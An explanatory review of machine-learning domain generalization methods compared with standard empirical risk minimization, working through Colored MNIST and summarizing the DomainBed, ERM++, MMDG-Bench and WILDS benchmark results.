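# Evidence that domain generalization methods rarely beat standard training

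## What domain generalization methods try to do

Domain generalization methods are training algorithms meant to make a machine-learning model work on data from sources it has never seen. Large controlled comparisons since 2020 have found that ordinary training performs as well as most of them when it is tuned with equal care.

A *domain* is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of drawing. Models often lose accuracy when they move from one domain to another. A diagnostic system trained at one hospital may do badly at the next, and a driving system that works in clear weather may fail in rain. One common explanation is *spurious correlation*, an association between a feature and the label that holds in training and can fail elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with cows and camels.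 Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by recognizing the background rather than the animal. It then misclassifies easy pictures, such as a cow on a sandy beach.

### Standard training and its neighbors

Standard training goes by the name *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. Put the labeled examples from all the training domains into one pool, ignore which example came from where, and choose the predictor f with the lowest average loss:

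(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of pooled examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. The average is an estimate of the *risk*, the expected loss on the distribution that produced the data. Statistical theory gives good reasons to trust this estimate when the test data come from that same distribution, but those reasons don't apply when the test data come from a different distribution.

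In *domain generalization*, the learner has labeled data from several domains and must predict well on a domain from which it has no data. A common goal is to minimize the largest Rₑ(f) over every domain e that might turn up, where Rₑ(f) is the risk of the predictor f in domain e. This is impossible for arbitrary domains, so something has to stay the same between training and test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) points out that the methods differ in what they assume stays the same.

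Two related problems are each easier than domain generalization in one respect. *Unsupervised domain adaptation* provides unlabeled data from the target domain, such as scans from the new hospital without their diagnoses. *Subpopulation shift* involves no new domain, only a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard example, the Waterbirds dataset, in which photographs of waterbirds and landbirds are pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model that relies on the background can have high average accuracy and still fail on that group.

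| Setting | What the learner has in training | What it faces at test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labeled data from one distribution | New inputs from the same distribution |
| Domain generalization | Labeled data from several domains | Inputs from a domain absent from training |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labeled source data and unlabeled target data | Inputs from that target domain |
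| Subpopulation shift | Labeled data from every group, sometimes with group labels | The same groups in other proportions |

Several algorithms now presented as domain generalization methods were first developed for settings in the table's other rows, which may help explain why they perform poorly when they do.

### Colored MNIST by hand

MNIST is a collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem that is simple enough to work out on paper and on which ERM is bound to fail.

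Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. That label is flipped with probability 25%, and the result is treated as the true label, so the shape of the digit predicts the true label at most 75% of the time. The image is colored red if the true label is 1 and green if it is 0, but the color is swapped with probability 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second, and 90% in the test domain. Two simple rules then have the following accuracies.

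| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Predict from color | 80% | 90% | 10% |

ERM pools the two training domains. If they are equally large, the color rule is right on 85% of the pooled data, ten points more than the shape rule. Using both features doesn't improve accuracy. When shape and color disagree, color favors its label by odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, while shape favors the other label by 3 to 1. Shape can therefore change the best predictor's confidence but not its answer. The most accurate rule on the pooled data is to predict from color alone, and that rule is right only 10% of the time in the test domain.

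ERM relies on color because color is the better feature in the training data, not because the optimization failed. An *invariant predictor*, one that uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, would have to ignore color. It would score 75% in every domain, ten points below ERM in training. ERM ignores the evidence that could justify this loss, which is that color is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both.

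Colored MNIST has noisy labels, so its invariant feature only partly predicts them, and a model must also use the spurious feature to maximize training accuracy. In a photograph of a cow, by contrast, the animal's shape is enough to identify it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that ERM can rely on spurious features even when the invariant feature is sufficient, because a spurious correlation skews the training data in ways that affect what gradient descent finds.

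### Searching for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the best-known attempt to use the discarded information. It divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w on top of those features. The aim is a representation for which a single classifier is the best one in every training domain at once:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each training domain e

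Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes this version impractical for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed w at the number 1 and replaced the constraints with a penalty. The result, IRMv1, is the version that most people mean by IRM:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The gradient measures how much scaling the model's output up or down for domain e alone could improve performance on that domain. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for this potential improvement.

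On Colored MNIST, the penalty works as intended. For a model that uses only color and outputs log-odds of +a for red and −a for green, the best a is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, in the first training domain and ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, in the second. Because these values differ, the penalty vanishes in both domains only at a = 0, which amounts to guessing. For a model that uses only shape, the best value is ln(0.75/0.25), about 1.10, in both domains, so the penalty vanishes there. With λ large enough, the shape model has a lower total loss than the color model despite its higher training error.

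The reported results were close to this calculation. Over ten runs, ERM averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. Its training accuracy exceeds the 85% achievable from color alone, presumably because the network memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM averaged 70.8% in training and 66.9% in test, while ERM trained on gray versions of the same images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM therefore closed most of the gap in test accuracy between ERM trained on colored images and ERM trained on gray ones, though the problem was designed to have exactly the structure that IRM is meant to detect.

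Why expect a relation that held in two domains to hold in a third? The argument of Arjovsky and colleagues runs through causation. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and let X₂ be an effect of Y:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

A regression of Y on X₁ alone has the coefficient 1 whatever σ² is. A regression on both variables gives X₂ the coefficient σ²/(σ² + 1), which varies between domains, from 0.91 when σ² is 10 to 0.95 when it is 20. A new domain in which somebody sets X₂ to a million would ruin this regression's predictions, but not those of the regression on X₁ alone, the cause of Y. IRM thus assumes that relations that are stable across the training domains will stay stable in new ones, and that the training domains differ enough to reveal which relations are unstable. The paper's guarantee covers linear models but not nonlinear ones, and it requires more domains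 as the representation grows. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* later showed that IRMv1 can do worse than ERM even on very simple problems.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a blunter criterion: the risk itself should be equal across domains. Their method V-REx adds the variance of the m training risks to the usual objective:

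minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

When β is zero, the method is the same as ERM. On Colored MNIST, with error rates as the risks, the color rule has errors of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two training domains, which sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has an error of 0.25 in both, so its errors sum to 0.50 and have no variance. Once β exceeds 80, the shape rule has the lower objective value, even though its error is higher in both training domains.

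V-REx assumes that the shifts at test time are larger versions of the shifts among the training domains. Colored MNIST satisfies this assumption exactly. Its test distribution equals eight times the first training distribution minus seven times the second, and the color rule's accuracy follows the same formula, 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. Real domains may not fit the assumption so well. V-REx also has trouble when one domain is noisier than another. If one hospital's scans are blurred, a model can equalize its risks only by predicting worse on the sharp ones. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that IRM handles this situation better.

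They also give a reason for caution about the Colored MNIST figures. Their table lists the ERM and IRM results next to their own, and they warn in the caption that some entries come from tuning on the test set, which a real user of these methods would not have.

### Matching features across domains

An older family of methods looks for features that have the same distribution in every domain. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, compare the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of a network's d features in two domains and penalize the difference:

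classification loss + λ · (1/4d²) ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

where the norm adds up the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices. The classification loss has to be there. Without it, a network could map every image to the same point, which makes the covariances agree perfectly and the features useless.

Domain-adversarial neural networks, or DANN, replace the covariances with an opponent. In the design of Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, a feature extractor F feeds both a label predictor C and a domain classifier D, which tries to tell from the features which domain an example came from. With L for the label loss and M for the domain loss, training looks for a balance point of

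L(C∘F) − λ M(D∘F)

that F and C push down and D pushes up. In other words, D gets better at recognizing domains while F removes whatever D relies on. In practice this takes one extra layer between F and D, which passes features forward unchanged and reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back.

DANN is motivated by a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving aside terms for sample size, the theorem says that a classifier's error in the target domain is at most the sum of its error in the source domain, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both. DANN is designed to reduce the second term. It cannot reduce the third, so it must assume that one good classifier for both domains exists.

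CORAL and DANN began as methods for unsupervised domain adaptation, where they match features from the training data to features from unlabeled target data. Domain generalization has no target data, so they match the training domains to each other, with no guarantee that a new domain will match them too. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in every domain, so a feature that records only the color already has the same distribution everywhere, and neither method penalizes it. A variant of DANN that matches features separately within each class would penalize it, since 80% of the images with label 1 are red in one training domain and 90% in the other. Matching can also do harm when the label proportions really differ between domains. If one hospital sees sicker patients than another, forcing the features to match pushes the model toward predicting the same rate of illness at both.

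### Preparing for the worst mixture

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, keeps all the features and changes the target of the minimization. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training data into groups and minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over f the maximum over groups g of R_g(f)

This is equivalent to preparing for every possible mixture of the groups, because the worst mixture always puts all its weight on one group. The method requires a group label for each example during training, but not at test time.

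The rule GroupDRO learns depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the two training domains of Colored MNIST, where color is right 80% and 90% of the time, the color rule's worst error is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%, so GroupDRO keeps the color rule. No mixture of these two domains resembles the test domain, where color is right 10% of the time. If there is instead one group for each combination of color and label, the color rule gets every example wrong in two of the four groups, while the shape rule's error is 25% in all four, so GroupDRO drops the color rule. The test domain contains the same four groups in different proportions, which makes the problem a subpopulation shift. But defining these groups requires knowing beforehand that color is the problem and recording it for every training image.

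When a large network fits every training example, the worst group's loss falls to zero along with the average loss, so the same network minimizes both. Sagawa and colleagues found that GroupDRO needs strong regularization or early stopping to help much.

### Blending domains and rehearsing the shift

Inter-domain Mixup is ERM on artificial examples, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe as linear interpolations between examples from random pairs of domains. It combines an example (x, y) from one domain with an example (x′, y′) from another, using a weight t between 0 and 1, and trains on the input tx + (1−t)x′ with the label ty + (1−t)y′. The method rests on the assumption that unseen domains lie between the training domains and that labels vary smoothly between them. It doesn't make color less predictive in Colored MNIST, because blending a red image labeled 1 with a green image labeled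 0 mixes the colors in the same proportion as the labels.

Meta-learning methods rehearse the shift during training. MLDG, short for meta-learning for domain generalization, is the algorithm of Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*. At every step it sets aside some of the training domains as a mock test. It computes a gradient step on the remaining domains and then measures the loss on the mock test *after* that step. With F for the loss on the remaining domains, G for the loss on the mock test, θ for the model's parameters and α for the step size, the objective is

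minimize F(θ) + β G(θ − αF′(θ))

To first order, this objective equals F(θ) + βG(θ) − αβ F′(θ)·G′(θ). The first two terms are ordinary training on both sets of domains. The last term favors parameters at which the two gradients point the same way, so that an update that lowers the loss on one set also lowers it on the other. The same method applies to reinforcement learning, where the domains are variants of an environment with the same reward.

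This approach assumes that the differences among the training domains resemble the difference between them and the real test domain. Colored MNIST violates this assumption. Color predicts the label in the same direction in both training domains, so a step toward using color in one also lowers the loss in the other, and simulating a domain shift between them does not discourage the model from using color.

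Judging every method on one toy problem is partly unfair, since CORAL, DANN, Mixup and MLDG were designed for other kinds of shift. But the exercise shows that each method relies on a different assumption about how the next domain will differ from the previous ones, and can be expected to help only where that assumption holds.

### What researchers expected around 2020

ERM uses any feature that helps on the pooled data, whether or not it is reliable. As Nagarajan and colleagues summarize the case for domain generalization methods, an algorithm given the domain labels might be able to identify the invariant features and rely on them alone. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that robust methods such as GroupDRO interpolate between the training domains, whereas learning invariances with IRM "buys extrapolation powers".

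Doubts appeared from the start, some of them in the papers that proposed these methods. Li and colleagues remarked in 2017 that pooling all the source domains can outperform many methods built for the problem. The IRM paper closes with a dialogue between two graduate students, who observe that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often the same everywhere, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. Most image benchmarks in this field consist of pictures that people labeled this way.

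Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the first large test using DomainBed, their software for comparing ERM and its competitors under identical conditions. After the first DomainBed results appeared, Nagarajan and colleagues argued that ERM still failed in the characteristic way, and that its strong showing probably meant nobody had yet found a substantial improvement on it, rather than vindicating ERM.

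## Controlled comparisons on image and multimodal benchmarks

Before DomainBed, published results didn't show how much of a method's accuracy came from the method itself. On PACS, a popular benchmark, a model trains on three styles of picture and must recognize objects in a fourth. The best published average accuracy rose from 69% in 2017 to 88% in 2020. But over the same period, researchers moved from AlexNet to ResNet-18 and then to the larger ResNet-50 (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*). Tuning practices also varied, and some researchers didn't report how they chose their hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data.

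### One protocol for fourteen methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented all the methods themselves. The version of DomainBed they published in 2021 covers 14 algorithms and seven datasets, and its results come from 58,000 trained models.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between color and label | 3 | 2 | 70,000 |
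| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 6 | 10 | 70,000 |
| PACS | Style: art, cartoon, photo, sketch | 4 | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Which of four photo collections | 4 | 5 | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | Style: art, clip art, product picture, photo | 4 | 65 | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 4 | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Style, from photo to quick drawing | 6 | 345 | 586,575 |

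For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one, then repeated this with every other domain hidden. They tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters per algorithm for each hidden domain, including hyperparameters that all the algorithms share, such as the learning rate. Except on the digit datasets, every run started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, and used the same data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes). They ran the entire study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include variation due to luck in tuning, which earlier papers often ignored.

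The 14 algorithms include ERM, IRM, V-REx, CORAL, DANN, GroupDRO, Mixup and MLDG. Two of the other six, MMD and class-conditional DANN (C-DANN), match features across domains in other ways. MTL and ARM give the classifier a summary of the domain as an extra input. SagNet randomizes an image's style during training, and RSC suppresses the features that the network activates most.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz first compared ERM with published results. On the four datasets used most in earlier work, ERM averaged 81.9% accuracy, against 81.6% for a composite of the best published competitor on each. ERM did worse on PACS, where it reached 85.5% against a published 87.8% for RSC. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under their own protocol, it reached only 85.2%. Either something other than the algorithm had raised the published figure, or their implementation of RSC was weaker than the original.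 They leave the second possibility open, and say that some methods may improve on ERM with stronger implementations.

### Ties, losses and one exception

The table gives the accuracies from DomainBed's own runs. The first two columns of figures use *training-domain validation*, which sets aside a fifth of each training domain and keeps the model most accurate on those images. The last column uses *leave-one-domain-out* selection, which scores each hyperparameter setting on training domains held out in turn.

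| Method | Average, training-domain validation | DomainNet alone | Average, leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.5 | 41.5 | 65.0 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 40.3 | 63.6 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 39.2 | 63.8 |
| MLDG | 66.7 | 41.2 | 64.0 |
| ERM | 66.6 | 40.9 | 63.2 |
| MTL | 66.2 | 40.6 | 63.5 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 38.3 | 63.4 |
| ARM | 66.1 | 35.5 | 62.2 |
| RSC | 66.1 | 38.9 | 62.7 |
| C-DANN | 65.6 | 38.3 | 62.2 |
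| V-REx | 65.6 | 33.6 | 60.6 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 33.9 | 62.0 |
| GroupDRO | 64.8 | 33.3 | 62.7 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 23.4 | 60.7 |

Under training-domain validation, four methods scored higher than ERM and nine scored lower. The best, CORAL, beat ERM by 0.9 points, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. With only three repetitions, a t-test will miss many small differences, so this is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

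Most of the methods at the bottom of the table rank there because of DomainNet. Without it, IRM's deficit relative to ERM shrinks from 1.2 points to about a quarter of a point, and V-REx slightly outperforms ERM. Both methods did about as well as ERM on the other six datasets and much worse on DomainNet, so the table doesn't show that they harm performance in general. MMD's DomainNet average has a standard error of 9.5 points, which suggests that one of its three repetitions collapsed.

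The domain generalization methods were also no better than ERM on Colored MNIST, the problem that IRM was meant to solve. In the domain where the link between color and label is reversed, all 14 methods scored about 10% when models were chosen by training-domain validation, largely because this selection method favors models that rely on color.

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, CORAL averages 65.0 and ERM 63.2 under leave-one-domain-out selection. This 1.8-point gap contradicts their conclusion that no method improves on ERM's average by more than one point, whichever selection rule they use. The gap is less impressive than it looks, since almost two thirds of it comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita, where the figures vary a lot between repetitions.

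Whether a method passes the one-point threshold also depends on which datasets are averaged. CORAL and ERM tie on the two digit datasets, which lowers CORAL's average lead. CORAL is ahead on each of the other five, by an average of 1.3 points. Its clearest lead is on OfficeHome, where it scores 68.7% against ERM's 66.5%, each with a standard error of 0.3. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the 91 comparisons with ERM in the full table. So CORAL probably has a small advantage on some image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM or CORAL to practitioners.

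### What moved ERM's own score

A difference of a point or two looks small next to the effect of changing the network. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replaced ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 and kept the same training method, ERM's average fell by 3.7 points. This understates the effect because the seven-dataset average includes the digit datasets, on which they didn't vary the network. On the other five, the larger network raises ERM's average by about 5 points, roughly four times CORAL's lead over ERM.

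Data augmentation raised accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. It added almost 5 points on TerraIncognita but lowered accuracy by about 1 point on OfficeHome. The networks were pretrained on augmented images, so the experiment probably underestimates what augmentation contributes.

Many methods also finish close to ERM because most of them become ERM, or nearly so, at some hyperparameter setting, as V-REx does when its penalty is zero. For IRM, the search drew the penalty weight λ between 0.1 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so about three of every 20 draws should fall below 1, where the penalty is comparatively weak. If the selection rule picks one of those draws, the "IRM" model may be nearly identical to ERM. A tie in the table therefore doesn't show that a strong invariance penalty is harmless, and it is weak evidence about whether the penalty would help someone who knew how strong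 to make it.

A budget of 20 trials may also favor ERM over methods with more hyperparameters. On PACS, ERM did no better with 100 trials (85.2%) than with 20 (85.5%). IRM's search has to cover a penalty weight and a warm-up period, which ERM doesn't have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that no experiment can prove a claim such as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM", because it doesn't specify an exact setting. They can show only that 13 particular implementations gained little or nothing over ERM on the datasets and with the search ranges they used. They leave readers to judge whether those settings matter.

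### Where the errors arise

A test accuracy doesn't reveal what went wrong inside the model. The network might have learned features that are useless in the new domain, or it might have learned good features and then combined them badly. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate these cases. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a simple linear classifier, and measure four error rates:

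- A, the model's error on the training domains;
- B, the lowest error on the test domains that any linear classifier could reach with the model's features;
- C, the error on the test domains of the linear classifier that does best on training and test domains together;
- D, the model's actual error on the test domains.

The actual error is then a sum of four parts:

D = A + (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

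Suppose the four rates are 2%, 10%, 15% and 30%. Then 8 points of the error arise because the features don't separate the classes in the new domain, 5 because no single classifier suits both the old and new domains, and 15 because a suitable classifier existed but training didn't find it. Measuring B and C requires labels from the new domain, so this method can only diagnose a failure after it happens.

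Galstyan and colleagues applied it to two datasets and found a different failure in each. The first dataset was a variant of Colored MNIST in which every domain gives each digit its own random color. Nearly all the algorithms, including ERM, learned features that looked the same across the training domains but differed in an unseen domain. The digits in the unseen domain were still easy to separate, but the classifier drew its boundaries in the wrong places, and its error there was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that adds to ERM a penalty on statistical dependence between features and domain. With the penalty at the right strength, its test error fell to 9%, the same as its training error.

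The second dataset was Camelyon17, in which a model detects tumors in small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. How similar the features were across hospitals did not correlate with the error at an unseen hospital. For the better models, the largest part of the error was B − A, meaning the features had lost information that separates tumor from healthy tissue at the new hospital. Ordinary ERM drifted the same way during training, even without a penalty.

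This suggested leaving the features alone, so Galstyan and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, using a method called BYOL, and trained only the final classifier on the tissue images. ERM's error at the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.0%. The specialized objectives did slightly worse than ERM on the same frozen features, with errors of 7.8% for GroupDRO and 8.1% for IRM.

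The size of that improvement needs some caution. The original model was a different network with random starting weights, so the experiment changed the architecture and the pretraining as well as freezing the features, and the drop can't be credited to any one of these changes. Galstyan and colleagues also say they looked at the test hospital while diagnosing the problem. The diagnosis is more useful than the 7.0%, because the main failure on Camelyon17 was not the kind that matching features across domains addresses.

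### A better-trained baseline

DomainBed tuned ERM's learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, and kept the rest of the training procedure fixed. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) studied how much more ERM could improve if they tuned the rest too. They kept ERM's objective and used domain labels only to fill each batch with equal numbers of examples from every source domain.

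Their changes are mostly familiar from other parts of machine learning. They train until accuracy on held-out training-domain data stops improving, whereas DomainBed stopped after a fixed number of steps. They then retrain for that length on all the data, including the fifth that had been used for validation. They average the network's weights during training. They train the new final layer alone for a few hundred steps before updating the pretrained layers, so that large early errors don't damage the pretrained features. And they start from a ResNet-50 pretrained with AugMix, an augmentation method meant to make networks robust to image corruption.

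ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets that aren't digits, compared with 64.2% for ERM. In an earlier version of the paper, Teterwak and colleagues added ERM++'s changes one after another to a slightly different version of ERM.

| Change added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 |
| Averaging the weights | 66.0 |
| Training on all the data | 66.5 |
| Training four times as long | 67.0 |
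| Training the final layer first | 67.3 |
| Choosing the length by validation | 67.6 |
| Starting from AugMix weights | 68.9 |

Averaging the weights alone gained 2.3 points, more than any of the 13 other methods in DomainBed gained over ERM under any selection rule. Weight averaging uses no information about domains.

Teterwak and colleagues also report that ERM++ beats every earlier method on these datasets, the best of which reached 68.1%. That claim depends on the starting weights. Without the AugMix weights, ERM++ reaches 67.6% and falls slightly behind two earlier methods, both of which started from ordinary ImageNet weights. Even with them, it is still behind on TerraIncognita and VLCS. The starting weights are a bigger problem for the result with a larger network, the vision transformer ViT-B. Accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.6%, but the recipe included a switch to DINOv2, a much stronger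 set of pretrained weights, and the experiment doesn't show how much the rest of the recipe contributed.

The work does establish that better training provides most of what two earlier methods added to a weak baseline, and with less computing. MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those of the pretrained model, improves plain ERM by 1.7 points. DiWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained models, improves it by 3.8. On top of ERM++ they still add 0.5 and 0.4. The earlier version estimates that ERM++ with the standard training length needs half of MIRO's computing and a twentieth of DiWA's.

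CORAL's lead also shrinks. In the table that compares ERM++ with its rivals, CORAL's figures are identical to DomainBed's, but the ERM figures come from a later run that scored three points higher on DomainNet. This reduces CORAL's lead over ERM on the five datasets from 1.3 points to 0.3. Only the ERM results changed, and the difference between the two ERM runs was almost as large as CORAL's original lead.

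The choice of pretrained weights can also change how the methods rank. Yu and colleagues suspected that pretraining on ImageNet labels gives models some information about the correct answers on benchmarks full of similar photographs. When they re-ran ten algorithms from weights learned without labels, and from random weights on the larger datasets, the rankings changed.

### Video, sound and vibration

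All of this evidence comes from still images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets and 95 transfer tasks, using 7,402 trained networks in total. The tasks include recognizing actions from video, audio and *optical flow* (the motion between frames), diagnosing faults in electric motors from vibration and sound, and judging the sentiment of people speaking on video. Dong and colleagues tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, selected the best settings by training-domain validation, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

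They summarize the outcome as only marginal gains over ERM, but their tables show the specialized methods doing better than that. Below are the average accuracies of ERM, three competing methods, and a model trained directly on the target domain.

| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | GMP | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video and audio) | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 62.6 | 71.1 |
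| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and audio) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults at unfamiliar speeds | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 77.5 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment across datasets | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 75.2 |

The gains of 8.3 points on motor faults and 5.1 points on kitchen actions are more than marginal. On kitchen actions, the best specialized method closes almost half the gap to a model trained on the target kitchen. The sentiment result is marginal. For the humans, animals and cartoons, Dong and colleagues note that MOOSA's lead of 2.0 points is comparable to the variation between seeds. But winning methods led ERM by 2.0 to 5.6 points across the eight action-recognition settings, so the smallest lead doesn't represent the others well.

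The second conclusion, that no method is best on every task, is sound. MBCD, which trains the network partly on the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself, ranked first in the table on kitchen actions but last of the nine methods on motor faults. GMP, which adjusts the gradients from each kind of input, ranked in the middle on kitchen actions and second on motor faults, but scored more than three points below ERM on sentiment. A practitioner who chose a method by its record on one task could easily do worse on another than with ERM.

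Three methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and input types, and MOOSA's lead averaged 3.5 points. No method in DomainBed had a comparable lead over ERM.

This result may not be a success for domain generalization, because MOOSA and CMRF could simply be better ways to train a multimodal network, with or without a change of domain. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, and CMRF tries to stop one kind of input from crowding out the rest. JAT is the most similar of the three to DANN, since it also removes domain information by reversing gradients, and its gain on motor faults was only one point.

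The gains also shrank when the networks changed. Dong and colleagues repeated the action-recognition tests for ERM and four of the methods, using transformer networks to process the video and audio. The best lead over ERM fell to 0.7 points on the kitchen dataset and 1.5 on the dataset of humans, animals and cartoons, and MOOSA dropped below ERM on both. On the second dataset, the new networks raised ERM's accuracy from 68.9% to 74.7%, higher than any specialized method had reached with the old ones. But they lowered ERM's accuracy on the kitchen dataset, so the smaller leads can't be explained simply by stronger networks making the methods unnecessary. The repeated tests didn't include motor faults, the task with the largest gain.

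Dong and colleagues argue that too little tuning can't explain the small gains, because every method had the same tuning budget. This doesn't quite follow, because eleven settings cover more of the possibilities for ERM than for a method with several extra hyperparameters. An equal budget may therefore hold the more complicated method back more.

No method stands out for robustness to damaged inputs either. Blurring the video lowered every method's accuracy by 8 to 13 points, and SimMMDG fell from second on clean data to seventh. Removing the video lowered accuracy by 36 to 44 points. When Dong and colleagues made a small change to ERM, hiding one kind of input at random during training, its accuracy with sound alone rose from 28.5% to 32.7%, and its accuracy with both inputs barely changed.

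Adding training domains improved accuracy more than changing the method did. With video and audio, going from one training kitchen to two raised ERM's accuracy by 8.5 points, while switching from ERM to the best specialized method added 5.1. For humans, animals and cartoons, the corresponding gains were 7.4 and 2.0. On motor faults, ERM gained 27.3 points, over three times the best gain from changing the method. Dong and colleagues attribute all three gains to one additional source domain, but the motor experiment went from one domain to three, so its figure isn't comparable with the other two. Extra domains also bring extra data, and the experiments don't separate the effects of variety and quantity.

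## Controlled comparisons on real-world distribution shifts

Most of DomainBed's domains are styles of picture or collections of photographs that researchers combined to create a shift. Few people need a classifier that learns from cartoons and sketches and then labels photographs. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the *WILDS* benchmark from shifts that users of machine learning already face, because robustness to artificial shifts may not carry over to real ones. They cite earlier work in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

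Koh and colleagues worked with experts in each application to choose datasets that met three conditions. The shift had to cause a large drop in standard models' performance. The metric and the split between training and test data had to reflect a real use. The problem also had to look solvable, which meant that the training data came from several domains and each example was labeled with its domain.

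| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Wildlife photo | Animal species | Camera |
| Camelyon17 | Image of lymph-node tissue | Tumor or not | Hospital |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Genetic treatment | Experimental batch |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule | Results of 128 lab tests | Family of similar structures |
| GlobalWheat | Overhead photo of a field | Positions of wheat heads | Place and time |
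| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic group mentioned |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Land use | Year and region |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Household wealth | Country, urban or rural |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer |
| Py150 | Python code | Next token | Code repository |

The first five are domain generalization problems, CivilComments is a subpopulation shift, and the last four combine the two. In FMoW, for example, the test images are more recent than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst. Several of the datasets have far more domains than any in DomainBed, such as iWildCam with its 323 cameras, which should help methods designed to find what stays the same across domains.

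### How much a shift costs

If a wheat detector trained on European fields does worse on North American ones, the shift may not be the only reason. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder for any model to detect. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the test data fixed and vary the training data. They train one model on the official training domains and another on a mixture that includes examples from the test domains, then compare the two on the test domains.

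This takes a lot of labeled data from the test domains, and they managed it for only four of the ten datasets in their main comparison. For iWildCam and Py150, they compared held-out data from the training domains with data from new ones, which is reasonable because they assigned most cameras and repositories to training or test at random. For CivilComments and Amazon, they compared average accuracy with accuracy on the groups or users for whom the model did worst.

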